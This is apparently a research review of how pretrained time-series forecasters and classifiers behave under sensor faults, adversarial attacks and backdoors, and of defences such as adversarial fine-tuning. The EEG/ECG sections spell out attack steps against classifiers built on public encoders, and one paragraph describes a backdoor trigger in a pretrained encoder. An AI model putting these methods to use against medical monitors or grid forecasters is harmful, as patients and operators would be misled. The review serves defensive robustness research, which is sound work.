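TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had the three highest ratios of the 21 models. The table compares them with TimeXer, which had the fourth highest, and with two simpler forecasters. The fifth column leaves out the electricity data, and the last column gives the MSE at the mildest of the five severity levels.

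| Model | Clean MSE | Faulted MSE | Ratio | Ratio without electricity | MSE, mildest faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 | 248 | 12.3 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 512 | 231 | 14.0 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 | 188 | 12.5 |
| TimeXer | 0.537 | 88.0 | 301 | 139 | 8.0 |
| Last value repeated | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 | 110 | 12.2 |
| GRU (a small recurrent network) | 0.680 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

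The three pretrained models also had the largest absolute rise in error, so dividing by a small error on clean data doesn't fully explain their poor result. The abstract of *TS-Fault* overstates their accuracy on clean data when it says foundation models have the highest. By mean squared error, TimesFM ranked second, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th. By mean absolute error, they ranked first, fifth and 11th.

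### Very large faults and one unusual dataset

The errors of the last-value forecast show how large these faults are. A fault can affect this forecast only by changing the last reading, and the forecast's MSE rose from about 1 to about 130. The clean errors are typical of standardised data, so the MSE is in squared standard deviations. The time-warped and dependency-fracture modes usually left this forecast unharmed, so nearly all of the rise must come from the other two modes. In those, the last reading was typically off by about 16 standard deviations, or 800 megawatts for the operator's load. Even at the mildest level, it was off by nearly 5 standard deviations, or about 235 megawatts. A simple range check would catch many such readings before they reached the forecaster.

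The two most severe levels account for 75% of TimesFM's average error under faults. Excluding them would greatly lower its score, but even at the mildest level the three pretrained models had the highest errors, although TimesFM's error was almost the same as that of the last-value forecast.

The large difference between the modes probably comes more from the size of the faults than from their kind. *TS-Fault* concludes that forecasters cope with corrupted observations but fail when the mechanism behind the data changes. That result might well reverse if a small change of mechanism were compared with a large corruption that lasted until the end of the input.

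The electricity dataset also inflates the ratios. TimesFM's ratio was 2,090 on electricity and between 148 and 334 on the other five datasets. The extreme ratio came from a small clean error. TimesFM's faulted error was slightly lower on electricity than on the first hourly transformer dataset, at 214 against 234, but dividing these errors by their ratios gives clean errors of about 0.10 and 0.70. The last-value forecast, whose clean error on electricity was about 2, had a ratio of only 85. *TS-Fault* instead attributes such extremes to the 321 closely related electricity series.

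Leakage may have contributed, since versions of TimesFM and Chronos were pretrained on hourly electricity data. TimesFM's clean error on this dataset was lower than that of any network trained on it, as one would expect if its pretraining data had included the series. Excluding the dataset more than halves the ratios of TimesFM and Chronos and nearly halves Moirai's, but the three remain the highest of the 21. The other five datasets are less varied than their number suggests, because the hourly and 15-minute transformer series are the same measurements at two sampling rates.

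The order of the models depends more on the choice of average. When *TS-Fault* ranks them by the median relative rise in error, TimesFM comes 18th, Chronos 17th and Moirai 10th. The paper also uses this ranking to find that clean accuracy and robustness are negatively correlated, with a rank correlation of −0.54. But half of the 120 combinations involve the two modes that did almost no harm and the rest involve the two that did enormous harm, so the median falls in the gap between the two groups and represents neither.

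The correlation between models' rankings by clean error and by faulted error is more informative when calculated separately for each mode. It is 0.93 and 0.95 for the two mild modes, and 0.03 and 0.06 for the two severe ones. Clean accuracy therefore predicted accuracy very well under mild faults but almost not at all under severe ones. These figures don't support the claim in *TS-Fault* that choosing a model by clean accuracy can be worse than choosing at random.

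### Whether the comparison is fair to zero-shot models

The 14 trained networks learned from clean data what each series normally looks like. A network trained on the operator's load was fitted to thousands of hours near 400 megawatts, whereas a zero-shot model has only the 336 readings in its input, some of them false. Comparing the two is fair for an operator choosing between them, but it can't show that pretraining makes a forecaster fragile. Training the TimesFM network from scratch on the same clean data would separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of training on the series itself.

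The four statistical methods are a closer comparison for the pretrained models, because they also receive only the faulted window. Their faulted MSE ranged from 119 to 130, and the pretrained models did 18% to 40% worse. This disadvantage is far smaller than the gap between a ratio of 555 and GRU's 1.1.

GRU's result should also be interpreted carefully. A forecaster that always predicts the same value has a perfect ratio of 1, since faults can't change its output. GRU's forecasts do vary, but its internal values always stay between −1 and 1, and in the usual design the forecast is a weighted sum of them, so no input can push it outside a fixed range. This is a simpler explanation than the one *TS-Fault* suggests, which is that recurrent networks dilute a fault by smoothing it. A tester could check the fixed-range explanation by limiting every model's output to the range of the training data.

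### Learned expectations or trust in the input

*TS-Fault* proposes that the pretrained models are fragile because they rely heavily on learned patterns, such as typical cycles and smooth behaviour, and can't recover when a fault breaks those patterns. No experiment in the study tests this explanation. The last-value forecast is evidence against it, because that method learns nothing, yet its error under faults was still about 80% of TimesFM's.

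The models may instead have followed the input too closely. Suppose a fault adds a false trend of 5 megawatts an hour to the last 48 hours of the operator's load, so that the last reading is 240 megawatts too high. Ignoring the usual daily swing, a forecast that repeats this reading stays about 240 megawatts too high, while one that continues the trend is 480 megawatts too high after another 48 hours. TimesFM may have done worse than the last-value forecast because it detected the trend and continued it.

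*TS-Fault* describes its severe modes as changes in the process that generates the data, but it scores every forecast against a future in which the change never happened. A power grid that enters emergency operation doesn't return to normal at the moment of the forecast, so the test gives better scores to models that ignore a structural break. Windmann and colleagues leave structural breaks and cascading failures out of their benchmark because they would need a simulator to generate the correct future. An operator testing for structural breaks needs two versions of the test, one with a false change in the readings and one with a real change that continues into the forecast period.

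Scaling is another likely cause. All three pretrained models rescale each window using its own readings, so a false level in the window passes into the forecast. Windmann and colleagues tested the effect of scaling in small trained models by adding reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which standardises each window and reverses the scaling after forecasting. Averaged over four network designs, RevIN raised the ratio of faulted to clean error under the worst fault by 0.05, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.27 on the four datasets. The increase appeared in all three training repetitions. When mild faults counted for more, the increase was smaller, and on air-quality data it became a slight decrease.

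These networks weren't pretrained, so RevIN can't show how much of TimesFM's error comes from scaling. A tester could measure this by turning off the model's own scaling and instead scaling its input with the mean and standard deviation of older, clean data.

### Chronos-2 under smaller faults

Windmann and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with a simple seasonal or last-value forecast and with five networks trained on each dataset, using 10,000 test windows per dataset. They scored each model by the same ratio of faulted to clean MSE, under whichever of the eight faults increased its error most.

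| Dataset | Chronos-2, clean MSE | Chronos-2, worst fault | Ratio, and place among seven models | Simple forecast, worst fault | Best trained network, worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | 0.349 | 0.429 | 1.23, second lowest | 0.477 | 0.352 |
| Wind turbine | 0.401 | 0.466 | 1.16, second lowest | 0.514 | 0.368 |
| Electrical transformer | 0.496 | 0.718 | 1.45, highest | 0.817 | 0.548 |
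| Road traffic | 0.602 | 1.150 | 1.91, highest | 1.537 | 0.728 |

The results agree only partly with *TS-Fault*. On the transformer data, which both studies used, the pretrained model was again among the most sensitive and GRU had the lowest ratio of the seven. But Chronos-2 had a ratio of 1.45, compared with 371 for the older Chronos in *TS-Fault*. Differences in fault size probably explain most of that gap. Chronos-2 under its worst fault was also more accurate than the simple forecast on all four datasets, whereas the pretrained models in *TS-Fault* did worse than every statistical method.

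The ratio of error under a fault to error on clean data can again make inaccurate models look robust. On the transformer data, GRU's error rose by only 6% under its worst fault, to 0.707, while Chronos-2's rose by 45%, to 0.718. The final errors were almost equal because GRU's error on clean data was much higher. Chronos-2 had a low ratio on air quality and wind power, but its forecasts on clean data were no more accurate than repeating the last value.

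Chronos-2's rank changed with the forecast target. On the transformer data, it had the highest ratio when the models forecast all seven channels, but the second lowest of the seven models, 1.69, when they forecast only the oil temperature over the same 96 hours. The most harmful fault also changed, from a stuck sensor to attenuation. Operators should therefore test faults on the exact quantity they need to forecast.

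A stuck sensor harmed Chronos-2 the most on both the transformer and the traffic data. Windmann and colleagues fill gaps and frozen stretches with repeated values without flagging them to the model, so it can't distinguish a broken sensor from a steady process. They suggest testing whether flagging them would help. Real monitoring systems can often detect missing data, so a test that leaves out this information may overstate the harm.

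The benchmark gives every model only 96 hours of history, less than a full week, which puts a zero-shot model at a disadvantage on traffic, where weekends differ from weekdays. Results also depend on fault severity. With more weight on mild faults, Chronos-2's ratio on traffic fell from 1.91 to 1.38, the same as PatchTST's.

PatchTST's results also show that a single training run can be misleading. On air quality, three runs had almost the same clean error, between 0.330 and 0.338, but their ratios were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. Small differences between trained models in *TS-Fault* may also be due to chance.

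Windmann and colleagues recommend checking the results against the system's own fault records, because their severity scale doesn't reflect how often faults occur. The operator could take past meter failures from its maintenance log, reproduce the same errors in clean load data, and weight each type of failure by how often it happens.

### Noise tests by a competitor

In *EIDOS*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) added noise to the inputs of Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0 and their own pretrained model, EIDOS, on the GIFT-Eval benchmark. EIDOS learns to predict both future values and an internal representation of the future. With random noise of 0.8 standard deviations (40 megawatts on the operator's load), CRPS rose by more than 50% for Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 and by about 31% for EIDOS. With the strongest impulse noise, which consists of isolated spikes, error more than doubled for Chronos-2 and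 Moirai 2.0 and rose by about 70% for EIDOS.

These figures come from the developers of a competing model, who chose the kinds and levels of noise. They report the noise results only relative to each model's clean error, although Chronos-2 was more accurate on clean data. If noise raised Chronos-2's error by exactly 50%, Chronos-2 would still match or beat EIDOS as long as its clean error was at least 13% lower than that of EIDOS. The experiment is good evidence that strong noise makes Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 less accurate, but it doesn't show that EIDOS forecasts better under noise.

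### Fault rankings and attack rankings

*TS-Fault* and the attack study by Zhang and colleagues both test TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, and they share three closely related datasets. The table's attack scores are RED scores from SimBA, the only attack that Zhang and colleagues ran on all three models. Higher scores mean more damage in both tests, but the two scales aren't comparable.

| Data | Test | TimesFM | Chronos | Moirai |
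|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attack, RED | 1.66 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| | Faults, ratio | 334 | 371 | 315 |
| Electricity | Attack, RED | 1.45 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| | Faults, ratio | 2,090 | 1,920 | 1,253 |
| Weather | Attack, RED | 2.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| | Faults, ratio | 148 | 55 | 53 |

When results are averaged over all the datasets in each study, the two tests rank the models in the same order, with TimesFM the most fragile, then Chronos, then Moirai. This is weak evidence of a link, because three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. The agreement also depends on the measure used, since Chronos's error rose slightly more than TimesFM's under faults in absolute terms.

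Switching from attacks to faults changes the gaps between the models more than their order. SimBA did far more damage to TimesFM than to Chronos, while the faults damaged both about equally on the transformer and electricity data. An operator who saw only the attack scores might choose Chronos as the safe model and not expect a large sensor fault to affect it so much. The attack scores for Chronos are also only lower bounds on the damage an attack could do.

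More direct evidence comes from small forecasters that Windmann and colleagues trained on inputs altered by projected gradient descent. Averaged over five network designs, this training lowered the ratio under the worst fault by 0.14 on air quality and 0.06 on wind power, where noise and other false values did most of the harm. It made no difference on the transformer data and raised the ratio by 0.02 on traffic, where missing data did most of the harm. Resistance to attacks therefore seems to extend to small errors spread over many readings, but not to lost information.

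A proper comparison would run both tests on the same model versions and windows. For each fault, the tester would measure how many readings changed and by how much, limit the attack to the same number and size of changes, and report absolute errors for both. The comparison would also need more models, because even with six, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

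No current model appears to have results for both gradient attacks and faults, since there is no published gradient attack on Chronos-2 and no comparable fault test of TimesFM 2.5.

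## Testing pretrained classifiers

Pretrained models can also classify time series, for example by deciding whether a heart recording shows a normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation. An attack can make a forecast gradually worse, but it succeeds against a classifier only if it changes the label by pushing the series across the boundary between two classes.

### The distance to the boundary

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each reading by a weight, adds a constant, and chooses the class by the sign of the total:

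$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

Suppose the weights are 0.5, −1, 2 and 0.5, the constant is −1, and a positive score means "normal". Four standardised readings of 1, 0, 1 and 1 then score 2. The absolute weights add up to 4, so an attacker who may change each reading by at most ε can lower the score to 2 − 4ε. The label flips once ε exceeds

$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{|s(x)|}{\sum_i |w_i|} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

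At exactly 0.5, the attacker lowers three readings and raises the second so that all four become 0.5, which brings the score to zero. If he could change only one reading, he would have to lower the third by more than 1.

To apply the formula to a neural network, a tester uses the correct class's lead over a rival class as the score and the gradient of that lead in place of the weights. The result is only an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. The tester can instead attack each series with increasing perturbation budgets and record the smallest one that changes the label. That budget is an upper bound on the true distance, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller one.

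### Scores for labels

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test series that the classifier labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct labels that the attack makes incorrect. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 series correctly, and an attack makes 40 of those labels incorrect but corrects 5 of the 20 that were wrong. Accuracy under attack is (40 + 5)/100 = 45%, and the attack success rate is 40/80 = 50%.

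The smallest changes contain more information than either score at a single budget. Accuracy under attack at a budget ε is the share of series that start with the correct label and need a change larger than ε to lose it, so a tester who records the smallest change for every series can draw the whole robustness curve.

Attack success rates need to be compared with the effect of random noise. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) attacked classifiers of brain recordings (EEG). In one test, random noise made 43% of the correct predictions wrong, yet accuracy fell only from 54% to 46%, because the noise also corrected many wrong predictions.

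Plain accuracy can also mislead when one class is rare. The seizure data in the same study contain 27,150 windows without a seizure and 2,690 with one, so a classifier that never reports a seizure would be 91% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, would be 50%, the same as guessing.

### From encoder to classifier

An encoder turns a series into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* (2026) compares two common encoders. MOMENT learned by filling in hidden patches of series from a large public collection. Mantis is a smaller model designed for classification. It learned by contrastive training, which typically pulls the embeddings of altered copies of one series together and pushes those of different series apart.

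To predict class labels, a user can freeze the encoder and train a new output layer on its embeddings, or fine-tune both together. Forecasting models can serve as encoders too. In *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026), Chronos-2 with a linear output layer did better than the newer MantisV2 across ten multivariate datasets.

The choice of output layer can distort the results of an attack test. *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (2026) follows earlier protocols and puts a random forest on top of Mantis but a support vector machine on top of MOMENT. The random forest's yes-or-no splits mask the gradient, so a gradient attack on that version of Mantis would fail even if the encoder were fragile. Giving both encoders the same linear output layer avoids this problem.

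How the classifier condenses the encoder's output can also affect robustness. In *Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026), noise lowered the OTISv2 encoder's balanced accuracy by 3.18 percentage points when the classifier used a special summary token, but by only 1.10 points when it averaged the patch tokens. In *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models*, Hofmann and Jamshidi Idaji (2026) found a similar difference between two ways of reading out the same EEG encoder when the electrode layout changed. Neither study ran attacks, but both are reasons to report a robustness score for the whole classifier rather than for a pretrained model such as MOMENT alone.

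Both the frozen and fine-tuned versions need testing. A frozen encoder gives an attacker an exact copy of most of the classifier, while fine-tuning usually improves accuracy and so may be what people deploy. *Beyond Accuracy: Robustness, Interpretability and Expressiveness of EEG Foundation Models* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) compared six pretrained models on ten EEG datasets. The best average balanced accuracy was 0.633 with a frozen encoder and 0.707 with fine-tuning. EEGNet, a 3,400-parameter network trained from scratch, reached 0.647.

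### Attacks through a public encoder

The attacker that Cong and colleagues describe downloads the public encoder but can't see or query the private classifier built on it. He also has 20 labelled recordings per class for the same task. The attack works as follows:

1. Run the labelled recordings through the public encoder.
2. Rescale the embeddings so that directions in which one class varies widely count for less, and average each class into a prototype.
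3. Score a new recording by the similarity between its rescaled embedding and each prototype.
4. Compute the gradient through the encoder and change every reading by 0.1 standard deviations in the direction that makes the correct class less likely.

The quantity to raise in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z(x), p_y)\big)}{\sum_c \exp\big(\cos(z(x), p_c)\big)}$$

where z(x) is the rescaled embedding, p_c the prototype of class c, and y the correct class. The prototypes stand in for the private output layer.

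The table shows balanced accuracy in percent on people whose recordings were not in the training data, averaged over three general EEG encoders (LaBraM, Neuro-GPT and CBraMod).

| Task (score from guessing) | Encoder | No attack | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement (25) | Frozen | 44.9 | 44.6 | 17.5 |
| | Fine-tuned | 53.6 | 53.4 | 40.8 |
| Emotion (33) | Frozen | 50.5 | 47.9 | 31.0 |
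| | Fine-tuned | 53.8 | 52.2 | 47.0 |
| Seizure (50) | Frozen | 58.3 | 58.7 | 24.0 |
| | Fine-tuned | 62.1 | 62.1 | 54.9 |

With frozen encoders, the attack pushed all three averages below chance, so it steered the classifiers towards wrong labels instead of just hiding the signal. When tests on people who appeared in the training data are also counted, the attack made 60% of correct predictions wrong with frozen encoders and 28% with fine-tuned ones.

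The attacker used gradients from the original encoder, which match those of the fine-tuned encoder less closely, so the results do not show that fine-tuning makes a classifier twice as robust. An attacker with the fine-tuned weights could probably do more harm, so a tester should attack each version twice, once through the public encoder and once with full access. The main results also come from a single gradient step, and a stronger search might find more damaging attacks.

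The attack probably remains partly effective after fine-tuning because fine-tuning leaves part of the encoder largely unchanged. Širca and colleagues examined two EEG models layer by layer and found that the early layers already held information about the task before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly changed the later layers.

The labelled recordings don't have to come from the same laboratory. With 74 recordings per class from one person in a different dataset, the attack on the movement classifiers reduced balanced accuracy by 16.7 points on average, compared with 20.1 points with the usual 20 recordings per class from the same dataset. But the attacker needs the correct label of each recording he alters. He also changes the recording after the software has filtered and standardised it, so someone tampering with the electrodes would have less control.

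These changes are far weaker than the noise in ordinary robustness tests. Changing each standardised reading by 0.1 adds about 1% of the signal's power. Širca and colleagues added white noise with about three times the signal's power, and all but one of their fine-tuned models lost 12 to 20 points. Fine-tuned classifiers lost 14 points on average under the attack, which used roughly a three-hundredth of that power. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks.

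So far, researchers have tested MOMENT only against random corruption. In *Breaking feature collapse*, the worst of four corruptions lowered the balanced accuracy of the largest MOMENT model with a linear output layer from 64.4% to 58.0% across 23 datasets. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) likewise built a pretrained ECG model to handle noise and missing leads rather than deliberate changes.

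A public encoder can also contain a backdoor. *BadTime* (2025) describes BackTransfer, which trains a pretrained classifier to react to a hidden triangular waveform, and this reaction carries over to later tasks. A search for small changes to the input would probably miss the backdoor, so users also need to know where their weights came from.

### Earlier attacks on trained classifiers

Research on attacking classifiers began with models trained on one dataset at a time. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) used 42 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection for classification, choosing sensor and medical data where an attack could matter. They trained a network to produce altered series and used it to attack two classifiers. The first was a convolutional network. The second used dynamic time warping, which stretches series to align them, and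 copied the label of the nearest training example. Because the second classifier has no gradient, they trained a small network to imitate it and attacked the imitation.

The attack flipped about 12,500 labels across the 42 datasets when it had full access to the convolutional network, around three times as many as when it had access only to the network's labels. Karim and colleagues conclude that all 42 datasets were susceptible, but the evidence varies widely. On the Trace dataset, three of the four attacks flipped no labels and the fourth flipped one. When the researchers chose a different target class, the same attacks flipped 9, 3, 1 and 37 labels, so the initial zeros were due more to the choice of target than to the classifiers' robustness.

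The study also set no limit on the size of the changes. If the series are standardised, as most in the archive are, the typical change was about 0.65 standard deviations on the Wafer dataset but 0.09 on one set of fetal heart recordings, so the counts for these datasets aren't comparable. Later tests did set a limit. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025), for example, ran six white-box attacks on all 128 datasets in the archive with changes of at most 0.1.

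Researchers still train networks to generate attacks. *GENADA* does this against classifiers trained on three UCR datasets, and its network produces each altered series in a single pass. The paper describes its setting as black-box, but the basic version needs the target classifier's gradients during training.

### Plausible changes at the right moment

An altered medical recording also has to look like something a body could produce. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that PGD left unnatural square steps in heart recordings, so they smoothed the changes. *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) explains that the method blurs the changes with several Gaussian filters at every step of the search. This mostly cancels changes that alternate between +10 and −10 microvolts but preserves slow bumps.

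*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) reports that the smoothed attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the recordings that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, and that two medical specialists couldn't see the changes to the signal. Slow changes may be the most dangerous kind. In *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, a dissertation at the University of Texas at Arlington, Tiwari attacked classifiers of heart and brain signals and found that changes below 5 hertz did the most damage in both. A filter that removed these changes would also remove part of the real signal.

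*SCAR* (2025) objects that attacks limited to 10 microvolts have little clinical relevance, because a cardiologist would recognise the jitter and filter it out. This objection is fair for jagged noise but weaker for smooth changes, and it doesn't apply when a watch raises an alarm with no doctor involved. *SCAR* instead forges medically meaningful changes in the shape of the heartbeat. These might mislead the cardiologist too, in which case the altered recording no longer supports the original label. A tester should therefore have specialists read the altered recordings without knowing which have been altered, and count a classifier's error only if the specialists keep the original diagnosis.

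An attacker who injects a signal into the patient's leads doesn't know when the monitor will start its next recording, so his signal may be misaligned with it. In the linear example, his changes to the four readings are −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If he repeats this pattern but it arrives one reading late, the changes become −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The score then rises from 2 to 3, and the classifier becomes more certain of the correct label.

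*ECGadv* (2019) designed changes to ECG signals that still worked when shifted in time and passed through heart monitors' filters, and reports a success rate of 99.64% in simulation. When *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) tried a different attack with real hardware, only three to five of 40 attempts succeeded. The classifiers and methods differed, so hardware may not explain the whole gap, but a success rate in simulation is poor evidence of what an attacker could do at the bedside.

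### Rare classes

Tiwari also found that minority classes were disproportionately susceptible to attack. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on few examples of a class draws the boundary close to them. This matters because the rare class is often the one the device is meant to detect.

Cong and colleagues used the same seizure recordings as Tiwari, so their results allow a rough check of whether attacks reduce accuracy more on windows with seizures. These windows are the minority, so if they lose more accuracy, balanced accuracy should fall further than plain accuracy. It did in eight of 12 combinations of encoder, training method and test, though once by a negligible margin. In the other four, accuracy fell more on windows without seizures, probably because those classifiers already missed most seizures before the attack and had few correct seizure labels to lose. Seizure windows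 therefore usually lose more accuracy, but not always, so a tester should report accuracy under attack for each class and separate missed seizures from false alarms.

### Conclusions that remain extrapolation

Zhang and colleagues attacked forecasters across several domains, but no published study appears to have done the same with pretrained classifiers. No attack on MOMENT or Mantis appears to have been published either. Ma and colleagues list adversarial attacks on pretrained time-series models as a direction for future work.

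| Conclusion | Direct evidence | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes can overturn labels | Classifiers trained on one dataset; four EEG encoders | MOMENT, Mantis and other general encoders |
| A public encoder exposes private classifiers | Three EEG tasks | Heart, wearable and industrial data |
| Fine-tuning weakens attacks made on the public encoder | The same EEG tasks | Other domains, and attackers with the fine-tuned weights |
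| Models that resist attacks on forecasts also resist attacks on labels | None | The whole claim |

The finding that forecasting models are most sensitive to recent readings is especially unlikely to hold for classifiers, because the part of a recording that identifies a gesture or an irregular heartbeat can occur anywhere in it.

The missing study would be fairly easy to run. *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* measures the clean accuracy of MOMENT and Mantis on the same 128 datasets that *Lightweight Defense* attacked with a limit of 0.1. A tester could attack both encoders, frozen and fine-tuned, within that limit, do the same to a small network trained on each dataset, and report the results by domain. MOMENT's pretraining collection includes public classification data, so the tester would first have to check it for overlap with those datasets.

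## Whether defences work and carry over to other models and domains

Researchers have tried to protect forecasting models by retraining them, averaging their forecasts over noisy inputs, screening the readings and editing the weights. Whether an operator needs these defences depends partly on what an attacker can do by preparing altered readings on a different model, without access to the operator's own.

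### Attacks made on another model

To measure attack transfer, a tester alters an input to harm a source model A, feeds it to a target model B, and compares the added error with that of an attack made directly on B:

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{E_B(x+\delta_A) - E_B(x)}{E_B(x+\delta_B) - E_B(x)}$$

E_B is B's forecast error, and δ_A and δ_B are the input changes found by attacking A and B within the same budget. A ratio of 1 means the change found on A harms B's forecasts as much as the one found on B itself. The tester should also add random noise of the same size to B's input, because damage no greater than the noise causes doesn't count as transfer.

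The ratio can depend heavily on which model the attack was built against. Suppose model A forecasts the average of the last 128 readings, model B repeats the last reading, and an attacker can change each reading by up to 12.5 megawatts. An attack on A raises every reading by 12.5 megawatts, which moves both forecasts by 12.5, so it transfers perfectly. An attack on B needs to change only the last reading, which moves B's forecast by 12.5 megawatts but A's by only about 0.1. A tester therefore needs to measure the ratio in both directions for every pair of models.

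Zhang and colleagues report in the abstract of their December 2025 revision that attacks transfer weakly between pretrained forecasters, and they conclude that each model fails in its own way. The abstract does not give transfer ratios or name the model pairs. Their conclusion is plausible, but transfer can also be weak because the attack search fits the source model too closely. According to *GENADA*, models trained for the same task can have similar gradient directions, and an attack transfers better when the two models' losses respond more similarly to changes in the input. An attack designed to transfer, such as the pooled-gradient method of Su and colleagues, might therefore work better on other models than ordinary PGD does.

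Results on tabular data are a reason for caution. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested several such models, including version 2 of TabPFN, the model family behind TabPFN-TS. On one dataset, inputs altered to fool VIME, which isn't a foundation model, harmed TabPFN as much as a direct attack did. How well attacks transferred varied widely between pairs of models, so a low average could hide a few substitute models whose attacks transfer very well.

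A uniform shift of all the readings transfers to any model that standardises its input. The resulting errors would count as weak transfer next to the far larger ones that a direct attack causes in TimesFM, but an operator with little spare capacity might still notice them.

Weak transfer hinders an attacker who has neither the weights of the deployed model nor a way to query it. It offers no protection to an operator who runs TimesFM as released, because the attacker can download the same weights, and little to a service that answers queries, because the attack by Liu and colleagues works without gradients. Even with weak transfer, an attacker who can query the service could prepare 20 altered inputs on open models and submit them all. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing the intended damage, at least one would succeed 64% of the time.

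Attacks on a public model can carry over to a privately fine-tuned copy, because the copy stays close to its source. *TransferBreaker* (2026) studies this case in speech recognition, where attacks made on a public model also work on private copies. The attacks on EEG classifiers through public encoders worked in a similar way. An operator who fine-tunes TimesFM on their own load data shouldn't assume that the new weights will resist an attack made on the original ones.

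Weak transfer between models could also help the defender. If an altered input distorts one model's forecast but barely changes the forecasts of two others, the median of the three stays close to its clean value. An attacker who knew the defender used the median would attack two or all three models together, so a tester should do the same before concluding that the median offers any protection.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

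Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on the inputs that harm it most. In the notation used for attacks, with θ for the weights, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

Here y is the true future, which the trainer knows because the training data are historical. Each round has two parts:

1. With the weights fixed, search for the δ within the budget that most increases the forecast error.
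2. With δ fixed, update the weights to reduce that error.

The search must be repeated after every update, because changes that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about 11 gradient computations instead of one. With the 300 steps that Zhang and colleagues used for testing, it would take 301, so trainers usually use a weaker search than a tester should.

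A linear forecaster shows what this training does to a model. If the loss is the absolute error and the forecast is a weighted sum of the readings, the worst case has an exact formula:

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \Big| y - \sum_i w_i (x_i + \delta_i) \Big| = \Big| y - \sum_i w_i x_i \Big| + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Adversarial training is then ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. A forecaster that repeats the last reading has one weight of 1, so its penalty is 12.5 megawatts. A forecaster that continues the latest trend doubles the last reading and subtracts the one before it, so its absolute weights add up to 3 and its penalty is 37.5 megawatts. The table compares the two forecasters' errors one hour ahead on two loads that rise steadily.

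| Load | Forecaster | Clean error | Worst error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10 MW an hour | Repeats the last reading | 10 MW | 22.5 MW |
| | Continues the trend | 0 MW | 37.5 MW |
| Rises by 40 MW an hour | Repeats the last reading | 40 MW | 52.5 MW |
| | Continues the trend | 0 MW | 37.5 MW |

Adversarial training on the first load would select the forecaster that repeats the last reading, despite its clean error of 10 megawatts. On the second load, an attacker can still move that forecaster by only 12.5 megawatts, so its robustness transfers in that sense. But its error is larger than the trend forecaster's, even when both are attacked, because it can't follow a steep rise. A neural network's sensitivity changes with its input, so for a real model, even the limit on how far an attacker can move the forecast needs to be tested on new data.

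Zhang and colleagues say in the December abstract that simple adversarial fine-tuning is cost-effective and makes models substantially more robust, even when the training data come from another domain. The abstract doesn't give the size of the gain, the domains or the effect on clean error. In a doctoral thesis, *Toward Generalizable and Trustworthy Foundation Models for Time-Series Analysis* (2026), Zhang likewise claims that transferable defences help in zero-shot use, but this isn't independent confirmation because Zhang is also the study's first author.

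Work outside forecasting suggests that adversarial fine-tuning may not always be simple. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that training an ordinary pretrained model to resist even small changes to its input can make it perform poorly on the new task. The paper proposes a schedule for the adversarial part of the training. For a forecaster, one such schedule would start with a small ε and raise it gradually.

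The trainer also has to decide which attacks to prepare for. *TransferBreaker* compared two ways of training private speech models fine-tuned from a public base model. The standard method trains the private model on attacks generated against its current version at each stage. The other trains it on attacks generated against the public base model, and this protected it much better against attacks made on the base. The second method suits an operator whose fine-tuned weights are secret and whose service accepts no outside queries. It would be a poor choice if the weights could leak or the service could start accepting queries, because an attacker who obtained the private weights could search for different inputs.

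Publishing a hardened model may help attackers fool other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that altered inputs made using adversarially trained image models fool other models more often than those made using ordinary ones. Nobody appears to have tested this for forecasting models. If it holds for them, a hardened release of TimesFM would be safer to run, but attackers could also use it to make inputs that fool closed services more often.

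A cheaper method trains a separate network to produce the changes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, use one to fine-tune pretrained forecasters. They arrange overlapping stretches of a series in a matrix and split it into patterns by strength. The strongest usually correspond to trends and cycles and the weakest to noise. The method confines the generator's changes to the patterns in between, then fixes the generator and trains the forecaster to lower

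$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consis}} = \| f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x) \|_2^2$$

where x_adv is the altered input. A forecaster that always predicts the same value would score a perfect zero on this loss, so the training needs other terms that reward accuracy.

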